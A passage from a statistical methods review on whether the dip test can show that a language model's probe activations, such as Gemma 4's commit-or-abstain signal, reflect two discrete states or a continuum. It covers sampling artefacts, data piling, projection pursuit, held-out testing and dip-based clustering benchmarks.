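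Balancing starts from real groups, but a prompt set can also produce peaks when the model's state varies continuously, as with the mix of trivial and impossible questions. Questions from three sources could give three peaks, and the dip test would then reject unimodality.

Keeping only extreme cases guarantees a gap, even if the scores follow a single bell curve. Keeping the top and bottom 5% of such a curve leaves two groups at least 3.3 standard deviations apart, so a dip test on them would be meaningless. Kumaran compared activations from the 100 most confident and 100 least confident trials to build directions for steering Gemma 4, which is a reasonable way to find a direction, but ran the dip test on all 2,000 trials.

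Less obvious filters have a similar effect. Researchers may drop questions that a model answers inconsistently, or prompts that human raters couldn't agree how to label. These cases are likely to fall in the middle of the scale, so removing them deepens any valley in the distribution.

### How the choice of scale can create peaks

Papers report a probe's output as a raw score or as a probability obtained from that score with σ. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) measures a model's leaning between "yes" and "no" as a difference of log-probabilities and also converts that difference into a probability with σ. Kumaran used the probe's predicted probabilities to calculate how much of the variance in its output the commit/abstain decision explained, but ran the dip test on the raw projection.

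The two forms can have different numbers of peaks. Let the raw score z follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance τ². The probability p = σ(z) then has a density proportional to

e^(−z²/(2τ²)) / (p(1 − p)), where z = log(p/(1 − p))

The numerator is largest in the middle. But dividing by p(1 − p) raises the density towards both ends, because σ squeezes a wide range of large scores into a narrow range of probabilities near 1, and does the same near 0. Setting the slope to zero gives

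tanh(z/2) = z/τ²

One solution is always z = 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The left side has a slope of 1/2 there and then flattens out, while the right side is a straight line with slope 1/τ². If the variance τ² is 2 or less, the line is at least as steep as the curve, so they meet only at z = 0 and the density has one peak. If the variance is greater than 2, they meet at two more points, where the density has its peaks, and 0.5 becomes a local minimum.

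When the raw scores have a variance of 4, the probabilities peak at about 0.02 and 0.98, and these peaks are almost twice as high as the valley between them. The dip is about 0.028, well above the critical value of 0.017 for 1,000 cases. With that many cases, the test would usually reject a single peak for the probabilities and almost never for the raw scores, although both contain the same information.

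SAS's *The Johnson SB distribution* (2020) plots four distributions of this kind. Three come from raw scores with variances between 0.4 and 1.6, and each of these distributions has one peak. The fourth comes from raw scores with a variance of 400 and is U-shaped. If the mean of the raw scores isn't zero, their variance has to exceed 2 by some margin before a second peak appears. For a mean of 1.66, which corresponds to a probability of 84%, it has to exceed about 4.8.

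More generally, a suitable monotone transformation, one that keeps all cases in the same order, can turn any continuous distribution into any other. The number of peaks therefore means little without a reason to prefer one scale. A decent reason to prefer the raw projection is that later layers receive the activation mostly through weighted sums, so equal steps along the projection have roughly equal effects on what those layers receive. This reason isn't conclusive, since transformers usually rescale each activation by its own length before computing those sums. Reporting the dip on both scales would show whether the result depends on the choice.

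### Why a non-rejection and a good probe score prove little

The dip test can miss two states that another method finds. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* shows this with simulated brain recordings. The dip test did not reject the hypothesis of a single peak for any dataset, including those generated from two states, but a direct comparison of graded and two-state models identified the two states in 49 of 50 datasets of one type. A non-rejection supports a continuum only if the test would probably have detected groups of the size and separation in question. Researchers can check this by simulating such groups before they collect data.

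A high probe score does not necessarily show that there are two states. Probe performance is often measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen case of the other. It is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one. In Kumaran's experiment, the probe that predicted whether Gemma 4 would abstain reached an AUROC of 0.94 at its best layer.

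A continuum can produce any AUROC between 0.5 and 1, including 0.94. Suppose confidence follows a single bell curve and the model abstains whenever confidence falls below a fixed cut-off. A probe that reads confidence exactly then has an AUROC of 1, although the distribution has one peak and no gap at the cut-off. Adding noise to the cut-off gradually lowers the AUROC towards 0.5.

Two real groups with an AUROC of 0.94 might not produce two peaks either. For two bell curves with equal spread, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and d is the distance between the means in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.94 corresponds to a separation of 2.2. A group that makes up 16% of the data needs a separation of 3.1 to have its own peak, which means an AUROC above about 0.986.

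The AUROC depends only on the order of the cases, so a monotone transformation cannot change it. Such a transformation can add or remove peaks, as the example with σ shows, so the AUROC cannot show whether a distribution has more than one peak, which is what the dip test is for. Kumaran calculated partial η², a share-of-variance measure, from the probe's probabilities. Linear rescaling does not affect this measure, but other monotone rescaling can, although Kumaran describes it as unaffected by either.

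### What psychology learned about types and dimensions

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether mental disorders are distinct types or the far ends of dimensions on which everyone varies. *The Duality of Schizotypy* (Mason, 2014) traces one such dispute, in which Paul Meehl held that people prone to schizophrenia form a distinct category, while Hans Eysenck treated the same features as a dimension of personality. Meehl and co-workers developed taxometric analysis to settle such questions from data. *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* describes a taxon, Meehl's term for a type, as a category with distinct boundaries. Any diagnostic threshold on a dimension is a convention, because a dimension has no such boundary.

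Taxometric methods examine how several measures of the same condition relate to each other. There are three common procedures:

- MAMBAC sorts people by one measure, cuts the list at successive points, and compares the average of a second measure above and below each cut. With two types, the difference is largest at the cut that best separates them, so the graph is an upside-down U.
- MAXEIG divides people into slices along one measure and calculates how strongly the other measures vary together within each slice. With two types, this association peaks in the slices that contain a balanced mix of both.
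- L-Mode combines the measures into one score and looks for two peaks in its distribution, which makes it the closest relative of the dip test.

Psychologists then compare the resulting graphs with graphs from simulated types and simulated dimensions. The comparison curve fit index (CCFI) summarises this comparison on a scale from 0 (a clear dimension) to 1 (a clear type), and values around 0.5 are inconclusive. In *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents*, the CCFI averaged 0.316 for the full sample, which points to a dimension.

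MAMBAC and MAXEIG use relationships between measures, so they can in principle detect two types even when each measure on its own has a single peak. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026), in *Categories or dimensions?*, note that taxometric methods depend on the number of people who belong to the type, not their share of the sample, so a large sample partly makes up for rarity. A larger sample helps the dip test less, because the smaller group's share still limits the dip.

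According to Toffalini and colleagues, taxometric studies of adults have supported dimensional structures rather than separate groups for most psychiatric conditions. Their review covers 14 articles on neurodevelopmental conditions. All five articles on whether attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder is a distinct type found a dimension, as did both articles on language impairment. Most studies of the same question in autism found a type.

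But every one of those autism studies had at least some signs of artificial admixture, meaning the combination of people from different recruitment sources, such as a clinic and the general population. Across the whole review, 20 of 31 analyses with evident or suspected admixture found types (64.5%), compared with 8 of 54 without it (14.8%). These percentages don't isolate the effect of admixture. It was most common in autism research, so differences between conditions may explain part of the gap, and one study of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder supplied 22 of the 54 analyses without admixture.

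A simulation by Toffalini and colleagues provides cleaner evidence. It generated a single bell-shaped trait, with no types, and three noisy measures of it. Everyone above the 99th percentile received a diagnosis. Each simulated study combined 1,000 people from the general population with 1,000 people who had a diagnosis. Over 1,000 repetitions, the median CCFI was 0.88 and the lowest was 0.80, so every dataset wrongly pointed to two types. A model with two bell-shaped components also had a better BIC than a model with one, by a median of 549 points.

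When they drew all 2,000 people from the general population instead, the one-component model had the best BIC and the median CCFI fell to an inconclusive 0.47. The taxometric methods no longer produced false types, but they did not clearly detect the dimension either.

In the combined sample, each measure would have two peaks, near 0 and 2.3 standard deviations. The numerically calculated dip would be about 0.01, close to the critical value of 0.012 for 2,000 cases, so the dip test might or might not reject. With 10,000 cases it would nearly always reject. The test is conservative, which gives some protection in small samples, but no statistical test can recover the people in the middle whom the sampling left out.

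Researchers who study language models do something very similar when they combine harmful requests with harmless ones, or trick questions with ordinary ones. Unlike the psychologists, they can usually add intermediate cases easily by writing more prompts.

### The case for reading two peaks as two states

Separate states are the simplest explanation for two peaks with a deep valley between them if the prompts are a fair sample, the scale is a natural one, and the researcher fixed the direction without using the cases being tested. Under those conditions, a continuum would leave no apparent reason for so few cases to fall in the middle. The dip test also rarely rejects bell-shaped data, which strengthens the argument.

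The argument is even stronger if the peaks match something observed independently. In Gemma 4, Kumaran found that the share of cases in the smaller component almost equalled the share of questions on which the model later abstained, and concluded that the projection was a "near-categorical commit/abstain signal". However, the probe had learned its direction from those same commit/abstain labels, so the match is weaker evidence than a match with an independent observation would be.

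Kumaran's behavioural results don't require two states either, so the only evidence for two states is the shape of the projection. The paper compares two accounts of how a model's stated confidence relates to abstention. In one, stated confidence is a noisy reading of how likely the answer is to be correct. In the other, it also contains a separate component linked to the decision. Kumaran's data favour the second account, but in both accounts confidence is graded and the model abstains when confidence falls below a threshold.

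The effect of rewording the abstention prompt is also hard to explain with two fixed states. The standard prompt told models to be very careful and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Abstention rates were lower overall when Kumaran used a neutral version without this warning. The projected activations come from before the model sees either prompt, so the wording cannot have changed them. Some questions must therefore have switched from abstention to commitment even though their earlier activations were the same. A graded state with a movable cut-off explains this easily. Two states could also explain it, but only if the earlier state influences the decision without settling it.

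A continuum can also shade into a pair of states, since a steep enough S-shaped function makes a graded quantity behave almost like a switch. For monitoring, the distinction may not matter much as long as the valley between the peaks stays empty on prompts the researcher didn't choose. Researchers can test this directly by adding questions of intermediate difficulty. The new cases should join one peak or the other if the model has two states, but fill the valley if it was only a gap in the question set.

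## Choosing the direction to test, and how the choice can create peaks

The dip test takes one column of numbers, so someone has to pick one direction, out of infinitely many, to project the activations onto. A poor choice can hide two real states, and a choice that depends on the data can produce two peaks when there aren't two states. The p-value is not adjusted for this.

Random data can show how large the effect is. Suppose each of 2,000 questions has an activation of width 5,376, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and a coin toss labels each question "commit" or "abstain". The data contain no hidden states and the labels mean nothing, so any second peak is an artefact of the direction.

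### Random directions and single coordinates

A random direction almost never creates a peak. Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* that most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately normal under suitable conditions. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions of the result for a finite number of points and dimensions. Each projection is a sum of thousands of small contributions, one per entry of the activation, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution.

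Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, found the exact conditions. As the width grows, the squared length of an activation, divided by the width, must converge to a fixed distribution, and the dot product of two randomly drawn activations, divided by the width, must shrink to zero. If the lengths vary from one activation to another, the projections follow a mixture of normal distributions with the same centre but different spreads. This mixture has heavier tails than a single normal distribution but still only one peak.

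Real activations may not meet the condition on dot products. A large average breaks it harmlessly, because it only shifts all the projections onto a given direction by the same amount. A single direction with much of the variance, like the one in the study of truth directions, is more of a problem because it would contribute heavily to many random projections. If the activations had two peaks along that direction, some of those projections would too.

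Random directions are also bad at finding groups that do exist. If two groups lie 10 within-group standard deviations apart in activation space, their typical separation along a random direction is only about 10/√5,376, or 0.14, because that direction is almost at right angles to the line between them. Dümbgen and Zerial warn against believing that high-dimensional data are normal because several projections look normal, and a few single-peaked random projections are equally weak evidence for a single state. Some multivariate tests, such as the one in *A Multivariate Unimodality Test Harnessing the Dip Statistic of Mahalanobis Distances* (Kolyvakis and Likas, 2023), do start from random projections, but they apply the dip to distances between points.

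Testing the 5,376 coordinates one by one has a similar weakness. *Projection Pursuit* notes that it is easy to construct ten-dimensional data whose obvious structure appears in none of the 45 plots of one coordinate against another. Greene and colleagues accept this limitation in their clustering algorithm, which cannot directly detect groups that don't line up with the axes. They suggest combining it with principal component analysis.

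### Principal components

The first principal component depends on the data, but in the noise example it doesn't create peaks either. Montanari and Zhou (2022), in *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, show that the projections onto it are still normal, with a standard deviation of 1 + √(d/n), where d is the width and n the number of cases. Here the standard deviation is 2.64 instead of 1, but the extra spread doesn't affect the dip.

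Principal components may miss the direction that separates the groups. If the smaller group makes up a share w of the cases and the group means are δ apart, the separation adds w(1 − w)δ² to the variance along the line between them. When everything else is noise with variance 1, the first component starts to align with this line only if the added variance exceeds √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of cases. This is a standard result on noisy covariance matrices. For 2,000 cases, equal groups have to be about 2.6 standard deviations apart, and a 16% minority about 3.5. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (Grozavescu and Girolami, 2026) points out that even then, an irrelevant direction that adds more variance can come first.

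### Difference of means

Using labels makes it easier to find the right direction, but also adds noise to it. In the example, the coin tosses put about 1,000 cases in each group. Each entry of a group's average has a variance of 1/1,000, so each entry of the difference between the two averages has a variance of 1/500. With 5,376 entries, the difference has a squared length of about 10.75, so its length is about 3.28.

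If we project the same 2,000 cases onto this difference, the two group averages are 3.28 apart, and the standard deviation within each group stays close to 1. Two groups of equal size produce two peaks when their averages are more than 2 standard deviations apart. The dip, calculated numerically, is about 0.025, roughly twice the critical value of 0.012, so the test would clearly reject a single peak even though the data are pure noise.

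With n cases in d dimensions, noise alone separates two equal groups by 2√(d/n), so false peaks appear whenever n is smaller than d. If the random labels mark 16% of cases as abstentions rather than half, the false separation rises to about 4.5, but the dip is only about 0.011, just below the critical value, because the size of the smaller group limits it.

This calculation assumes equal variance in every direction, which makes it too pessimistic for many real activations. In general, d should be replaced by an effective number of dimensions,

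d_eff = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λs are the variances along the principal components. If one component holds a third of the variance, d_eff is at most 9, and the false separation with 2,000 cases falls to roughly 0.1. Rescaling all components to the same variance before taking the difference, which some researchers do, would remove this protection.

### Trained probes and data piling

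A probe can put large weights on directions with very little variance, so unequal variances don't protect it. Suppose that we want a weight vector w that gives every "commit" case a projection of exactly 1 and every "abstain" case exactly −1:

w·hᵢ = yᵢ for i = 1, …, 2,000

Finding a direction that projects every training case exactly onto its label's value means solving 2,000 linear equations with 5,376 unknowns. Unless some activations are exact linear combinations of others, there are infinitely many solutions, whatever the labels are. Along any of these directions, all the training cases fall on two points, one for each label. Marron, Todd and Ahn named this effect data piling in 2007. It puts the dip at its upper limit, which is 0.25 when the labels are evenly split and 0.08 when 16% of the cases have the minority label.

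Long training without a penalty on large weights brings logistic regression close to exact piling, although that isn't its objective. On separable data, it approaches the maximum-margin direction, the one that leaves the widest empty gap between the classes. For the noise example, the standard theory of random data predicts that about 90% of the training cases lie exactly at the two edges of a gap 2.6 standard deviations wide, and the other 10% lie further out.

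Having more cases than dimensions doesn't immediately solve the problem. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, cite the classic result that a linear classifier can separate randomly labelled noise until there are about two cases per dimension, which is 10,752 cases at this width. Fisher's discriminant, the direction that best separates two groups relative to the scatter within them, reaches the same limit. Once there are more cases than dimensions, it gives equal groups of pure noise a separation of about 2√(d/(n − d)), which falls to 2 when n = 2d. For a width of 5,376, the false separations are:

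| Cases used for both fitting and testing | Difference of means | Fisher's discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.28 | each group on one point |
| 5,000 | 2.07 | each group on one point |
| 8,000 | 1.64 | 2.86 |
| 10,752 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 20,000 | 1.04 | 1.21 |
| 100,000 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

A penalty on large weights moves a probe away from the right-hand column. With balanced classes and a very strong penalty, the probe's direction becomes the difference of means.

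Running the dip test along Fisher's discriminant is an established method in clustering. Tantrum, Murua and Stuetzle used it in *Assessment and Pruning of Hierarchical Model Based Clustering* to decide whether neighbouring clusters should merge. On 572 samples of Italian olive oil with eight chemical measurements each, the Bayesian information criterion gave 28 components, and merging those without a significant dip left 13 clusters. They advised treating the significance levels as "rough guidelines", partly because they had chosen the directions to maximise separation.

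With 572 cases and eight dimensions, random labels would add a separation of only about 0.24, so the bias described in the warning is fairly mild. But the same method applied to activations could produce two peaks from noise alone. R Documentation's *Diptest for discriminant coordinate projection* describes a ready-made function that projects the data onto the direction that best separates two given classes and then runs the dip test. The function can calculate the p-value from a uniform distribution or by Tantrum and colleagues' simulation, but neither option refits the direction, so neither corrects for the effect of fitting it.

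### Searching for the largest dip

Projection pursuit is the search for directions along which data look interesting, which usually means far from normally distributed. Friedman and Tukey introduced it in 1974, and in 2005 Krause and Liebscher proposed using the dip to measure how interesting a direction is. The search needs no labels and no assumption about which behaviour matters, and it can use the differentiable p-value from Bauer and colleagues.

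A search over directions can also find apparent structure in pure noise. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, studied normal data with no structure. When the number of dimensions grows much faster than the number of cases, then for any distribution, some projection of the data approximates it. When the two grow in proportion, some non-normal shapes remain possible. When cases far outnumber dimensions, every projection approaches a normal distribution.

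When there are fewer cases than dimensions, their results imply that every shape is attainable if its average squared value is at most d/n − 1. The reason is the same as for data piling. One can pick a target value for each case and solve for a direction that produces those values. If the targets are small enough, the solution has length less than 1, and the unused dimensions can make up the missing length without changing any projection. For 2,000 cases the limit is 1.69. This doesn't restrict a search for large dips, because one can shrink any shape until it fits without changing its dip.

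Grozavescu and Girolami prove an exact version for searches that minimise kurtosis, which is lowest when half of the cases have one value and half another. If the number of cases, n, is even and there are at least n − 1 dimensions of pure noise, some direction in the noise reaches this minimum. A direction that separates two real groups would have higher kurtosis if values varied within the groups, so the search would rank it below the noise direction.

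More data helps slowly. With n cases, the sample's distribution function along a fixed direction differs from the true one by an amount of order 1/√n. Over all directions in d dimensions, Dümbgen and Zerial's bound on the largest difference is of order √(d/n). When d is 5,376, reducing that bound to the level for a fixed direction with 2,000 cases would take 5,376 times as many cases, or almost 11 million.

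With 2,000 cases and a width of 5,376, ordinary linear algebra takes only seconds to find the worst direction, along which the data form two perfect spikes. When cases outnumber dimensions, a practical search may miss the worst direction. Huang and colleagues show that some shapes may exist in the data but be out of reach for a broad class of algorithms, including many gradient-based ones, and they work out exactly which shapes those algorithms can reach.

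A better defence is to search a smaller space. Bickel and colleagues found that projections involving only a few of the variables all become normal in structureless data. Since the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, keeping a few leading principal components is more sensible than keeping a few coordinates. With 20 components and 2,000 cases, even Fisher's discriminant creates a false separation of only 0.2. The drawback is that the test cannot detect a behavioural mode outside those 20 components.

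### What held-out data can and cannot fix

*Rank-transformed subsampling* describes "dip hunting", a method that searches for a direction and tests it on separate data. It splits the cases at random into two halves. K-means finds two clusters in one half, and the line between their centres gives the direction. The dip test then runs on the other half, projected onto that direction. A probe or any other method, however complicated, can replace k-means as long as the two halves are independent.

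In the noise example, the held-out cases had no influence on the direction, so their projections follow a bell curve and the test almost never rejects the hypothesis of a single peak. Two real groups would still be separated in held-out data. It therefore matters a great deal whether the 2,000 trials in Kumaran's dip test overlapped with the trials used to train the probe.

Splitting costs more than it may seem to. Halving the test sample from 2,000 to 1,000 raises the critical dip from 0.012 to 0.017. The direction also becomes less accurate. Suppose that two equal groups are really δ standard deviations apart, and that we estimate the difference of means from m cases with equal noise in all directions. The separation on held-out data is then about

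δ² / √(δ² + 4d/m)

With m = 1,000 training cases, a true separation of 5 shrinks to 3.7. A true separation of 3 shrinks to 1.6, which leaves a single peak, but with 10,000 training cases it would shrink only to 2.7. A poor direction can therefore produce a single peak on held-out data even when the model has more than one state.

Grozavescu and Girolami observed this problem in simulations with two real groups. As they added irrelevant dimensions, the directions found by an unrestricted search became nearly perpendicular to the true one, and their kurtosis on held-out data stayed close to that of a bell curve. With 12,800 held-out cases, the true direction ranked above the one the search selected, but this didn't help because the search had never found the true direction. With only 800 held-out cases, a spurious direction could rank above the true one.

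Two random splits of the same data can also give opposite answers. *Rank-transformed subsampling* gives an example, testing whether an average is zero, in which two runs of a single-split test contradicted each other up to 30% of the time. Combining 200 splits reduced this to below 5%. On gene expression data from 111 kidney tumours, combining dip test results from 6,000 splits separated the three tumour types clearly, whereas single splits separated two of them poorly. A simple way to combine p-values is to average them and double the result. This is valid however the splits overlap, but it makes a conservative test even more conservative.

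### Cases that are not independent

The p-value assumes that every case is an independent draw. A researcher who records 20 tokens from each of 100 prompts has 2,000 activations, but if all tokens from a prompt have nearly the same projection, there are effectively only 100 cases. A typical sample of 100 from a bell curve has a dip of about 0.03. That is below the critical value for 100 cases (0.051) but far above the one for 2,000 (0.012), so a test that counts all 2,000 activations as separate cases would find "two states" almost every time.

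Partial dependence has a milder effect. If each prompt contributes k tokens whose projections have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of cases is roughly n/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). For 20 tokens and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 activations count as about 190 independent cases, and the critical dip is about 0.038. Mixing tokens can also add peaks, for instance if activations at punctuation marks differ systematically from those at words. Taking one activation per prompt, always at the same position, avoids both problems.

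Paraphrases and duplicates are harder to spot. Ten rewordings of a question that is easy for the model will land close together and form a small bump. They also undermine the split, because a probe that has memorised one wording will also respond to another in the held-out half. Questions made from one template with different names filled in cause the same problems. The split should keep all versions of a question, or all questions from a template, in the same half.

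### Testing many layers and directions

Five directions at each of Gemma 4 31B's 60 layers make 300 tests, and at the 5% level chance could produce up to 15 rejections. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 1,000 held-out cases, this raises the critical dip from 0.017 to about 0.027, so the smaller group must contain at least 5.4% of the cases, instead of 3.4%, for the test to reject. The correction is stricter than necessary here, because each layer only adds to the running total and neighbouring layers give similar projections.

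Azizyan, Singh and Wasserman (2014), in *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering*, run the dip test on every coordinate and divide the level by the number of coordinates and again by the number of cases. They prove that this finds all the relevant coordinates in large samples if each has a dip above

√(2c·log(2nd)/n)

where c grows slowly with n. For 2,000 cases and a width of 5,376, c = log n would require a dip of 0.36, which no distribution can have. With c = log log n, the requirement is 0.18, so the smaller group would need 37% of the cases. The test can succeed with much smaller dips than the proof demands, but the proof offers little reassurance at this scale. It also leaves out groups that overlap on every single coordinate, such as two long parallel clouds lying diagonally.

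Researchers who choose the layer and the type of direction on the training half, and then run one test on the held-out half, don't need to correct for multiple tests. When they test many directions, the more common problem may be peaks unrelated to the behaviour. The dip test so rarely rejects bell-shaped data that most rejections probably reflect real second peaks, but among hundreds of directions some will separate prompts by language, length or format. A correction makes the significance level stricter, which removes accidents of sampling but not these real differences.

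### A step-by-step procedure

The following steps guard against each of these problems. They use the answer-or-abstain experiment as an example.

1. **Define the cases.** Record one activation per question, at the same token position. Put duplicates, paraphrases and questions from one template into families.
2. **Fix the direction on one half.** Assign whole families at random to a training half and a test half. Choose the layer, the type of direction and any penalty using the training half only. Before looking at the test half, write down the significance level and the smallest dip that would matter, and simulate whether the test could detect groups of the expected size.
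3. **Test on the other half.** Project the test cases onto the fixed direction and run the dip test on one question per family, with the number of families as the sample size. If more than one direction reaches this stage, divide the significance level by the number of directions.
4. **Resample by prompt.** Draw a different question from each family and repeat the test a few hundred times, then do the same with random subsets of families to see whether a few of them are responsible for the second peak. Draw the subsets without replacement, since repeated cases can inflate the dip. Repeat the whole procedure with new splits and combine the p-values.
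5. **Compare with shuffled labels.** Shuffle the commit/abstain labels in the training half, refit the direction, including the choice of layer, and project the test half again. If shuffled labels give equally large dips, the peaks don't depend on the difference between committing and abstaining.
6. **Compare with random directions.** Their dips show how common second peaks are in these activations generally. For a difference of means, shuffled labels are the more demanding comparison, because they produce directions that lean towards high variance.
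7. **Report the dip as well as the p-value.** Give the number of families, a histogram and the share of abstentions, which limits how large the dip can be.
8. **Repeat on new prompts.** Keep the direction fixed and use questions from another source, including some of intermediate difficulty. A random split cannot reveal a problem that affects the whole dataset, because both halves share it.

The theory doesn't determine which token position to use, how many cases to put in each half, how strong the probe's penalty should be or how large a dip matters. Researchers can settle these choices in advance and report results under reasonable alternatives. Defining a family is harder. Two wordings of the same question belong together, but two questions from the same chemistry exam might or might not, and how they are grouped can change the effective sample size severalfold.

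## How well dip-based clustering recovers known groups

Since 2012, computer scientists have built clustering methods around the dip test, which doesn't assign cases to groups by itself. They have scored these methods on datasets whose groups they already knew.

### Dip-means

Kalogeratos and Likas, in *Dip-means*, avoid choosing a direction by testing distances instead. They take one case, which they call a viewer, and list its distances to all the members of its cluster. If the cluster really contains two groups, a viewer in one of them should have many near neighbours and many distant ones, so its distances should have two peaks. The method runs as follows:

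1. Put all cases in one cluster.
2. Within each cluster, use every case as a viewer in turn and run the dip test on its distances. A viewer whose distances fail the test is a split viewer.
3. If at least 1% of a cluster's cases are split viewers, the cluster is a candidate for splitting. Its score is the average dip of its split viewers.
4. Split only the candidate with the highest score, using k-means with two centres. Try ten random starting points and keep the best split.
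5. Run k-means on the whole dataset from the new set of centres and return to step 2. Stop when there are no candidates left.

Kalogeratos and Likas illustrate this with two clouds of 200 points each. When the clouds were far apart, 71% of the points were split viewers. The share fell to 24% when the clouds were closer together, and to zero once their combined density had a single peak.

The method assumes that a single group produces single-peaked distances, which isn't always true. Suppose half of 5,000 numbers lie evenly between 0 and 10, and the other half between 4.5 and 5.5. Their density has one peak, in the middle. A viewer at 9 has neighbours on both sides up to a distance of 1, then only on one side, until the dense middle begins at a distance of 3.5. Its distances therefore have two peaks and a dip of about 0.018, well above the critical value. About 15% of the numbers would be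 split viewers, so dip-means would split the group.

Dip-means did very well on artificial data in Kalogeratos and Likas's benchmarks. Each dataset had 20 clusters of 200 points in 4, 16 or 32 dimensions, and there were 30 datasets for each setting. Dip-means found an average of 20.0 clusters in every setting. G-means, which keeps splitting until each cluster looks normally distributed, found 20.3 to 20.5 when the clusters were bell-shaped. When 60% of them had other shapes, it found between 79 and 134. Dip-means has the advantage here because it doesn't split a cluster just for having an unusual shape.

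Results on real data were mixed. The Pendigits dataset describes each handwritten digit by 16 numbers. Coil-100 contains photographs of objects from 72 angles, which Kalogeratos and Likas converted into counts of 1,000 local image features. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures agreement with the known labels, from about 0 for random assignment to 1 for perfect agreement. Pg-means, a competing method that fits bell-shaped clusters and tests the fit along random projections, could not run on the Coil data.

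| Data | Known groups | Dip-means: groups found | Dip-means: ARI | Pg-means: groups found | Pg-means: ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three digits, test set | 3 | 3 | 0.879 | 4 | 0.835 |
| Three digits, training set | 3 | 3 | 0.963 | 5 | 0.655 |
| Four digits, test set | 4 | 4 | 0.626 | 10 | 0.576 |
| Four digits, training set | 4 | 4 | 0.522 | 8 | 0.439 |
| All digits, test set | 10 | 7 | 0.343 | 13 | 0.447 |
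| All digits, training set | 10 | 9 | 0.435 | 14 | 0.494 |
| Three objects | 3 | 3 | 1.000 | – | – |
| Four objects | 4 | 5 | 0.912 | – | – |
| Five objects | 5 | 4 | 0.772 | – | – |

Dip-means found the right number of groups in five of the nine datasets, but even then its clusters didn't always match the known groups. On the four-digit training set, it found four clusters but had an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of only 0.522. On the two sets with all ten digits, pg-means matched the labels better than dip-means did, even though its number of clusters was further from ten in one set and equally far in the other.

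The labels are also an imperfect standard. X-means, which uses BIC to decide when to split clusters, found eight clusters among the photographs of three objects. Kalogeratos and Likas suggest it had grouped images taken from similar angles. Those groups may be real, but the labels record only which object each photograph shows.

Most competing methods estimate the number of clusters, as dip-means does, but in one comparison Kalogeratos and Likas gave the competing method the correct number. They tested both methods on two and three nested rings. A version of dip-means that works with similarities instead of distances recovered the rings in both cases. The matching version of k-means failed on the three rings, even with the correct number and 50 random starts.

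### UniDip and SkinnyDip

The dip algorithm produces a modal interval as well as a number. This interval is where the closest single-peaked distribution function is steepest, so it usually marks a peak in the data. *Skinny-dip* (Maurus and Plant, 2016) uses these intervals to find clusters directly.

UniDip, the one-dimensional part of the method, first runs the dip test on the whole column. If the test rejects a single peak, UniDip tests the cases inside the modal interval, then the stretches to its left and right, and repeats this wherever it finds more than one peak. Each final interval becomes a cluster, and everything outside the intervals counts as noise.

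*Incorporating User's Preference into Attributed Graph Clustering* (Ye, Mautz and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar recursion to find the one cluster that contains a chosen case. In its example, the data form three clusters along an axis. The first test gives a p-value of 0 and an interval that doesn't contain the chosen case, so the method discards everything on the far side of the interval. The second test also gives 0, but the case is inside the interval, so the method keeps only the cases in it. The third test gives 0.937, and the method stops. The same procedure could show which peak a particular prompt belongs to.

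SkinnyDip extends UniDip to several dimensions. It runs UniDip on the first axis, takes the cases in each interval it finds, runs UniDip on those cases along the second axis, and so on. The resulting clusters are boxes, or their higher-dimensional equivalent. The method never calculates distances between cases in the full space, and in practice its running time grows in proportion to the size of the data.

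SkinnyDip's main advantage is its tolerance of noise. In the main example from Maurus (2017), *Exploratory Knowledge-Mining from Complex Data Contexts in Linear Time*, 80% of the points are uniform background noise. K-means does badly there because it has to assign every point to a cluster, including the background points, which SkinnyDip can leave out.

Evenly spread background noise is unusually easy for the dip test to handle, however. It adds the same height to the density everywhere, so every peak and valley stays where it was. With 80% background and two tight clusters of 10% each, the dip can still reach 0.05, about twice the critical value for 500 cases. In a projection of model activations, unrelated cases are more likely to form a bell curve, whose slope can hide a small cluster. Success with 80% even noise is therefore weak evidence that the test can find a rare behaviour among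 ordinary prompts.

The even background also causes more false rejections than bell-shaped data would, because at the 5% level the test wrongly rejects unimodality in about 5% of flat stretches. If the recursion ran 20 independent tests on such stretches, the chance of at least one false rejection would be 64%.

Maurus describes several cases where SkinnyDip fails. In one, two rectangular clusters overlap when projected onto the horizontal axis, so SkinnyDip treats them as one cluster on that axis and separates them only on the vertical one. The box it draws around each cluster is therefore too wide and includes noise beside the cluster. Boxes also fit round clusters poorly.

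SkinnyDip's results get worse quickly as the number of dimensions rises, partly because it trims the clusters on every axis. If UniDip keeps 90% of a cluster on each axis, and the losses are independent, only 12% of the cluster is left after 20 axes, and nothing would be left after the 5,376 axes of Gemma 4 31B's activations.

Bauer and colleagues point out that UniDip labels too many points in the tails of clusters as outliers. After UniDip finishes, their version, TailoredDip, searches the spaces between clusters for further structure and assigns any it finds to the best-fitting neighbouring cluster. This reduces the problem, but TailoredDip still needs a suitable set of axes.

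### Methods that learn their directions

Several later methods search for those axes. SparseDip, an addition to SkinnyDip, uses gradient ascent to look for directions with the largest dip. Projected dip-means replaces the distances in dip-means with projections of the cases onto a set of axes. M-Dip tests a path of neighbouring points from one cluster to another.

Dip'n'Sub, by Bauer and colleagues, looks for a direction along which as many cases as possible belong to clusters with several peaks. For a direction ρ, it minimises

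(1/N) · Σᵢ |Cᵢ| · p(dip of cluster Cᵢ along ρ)

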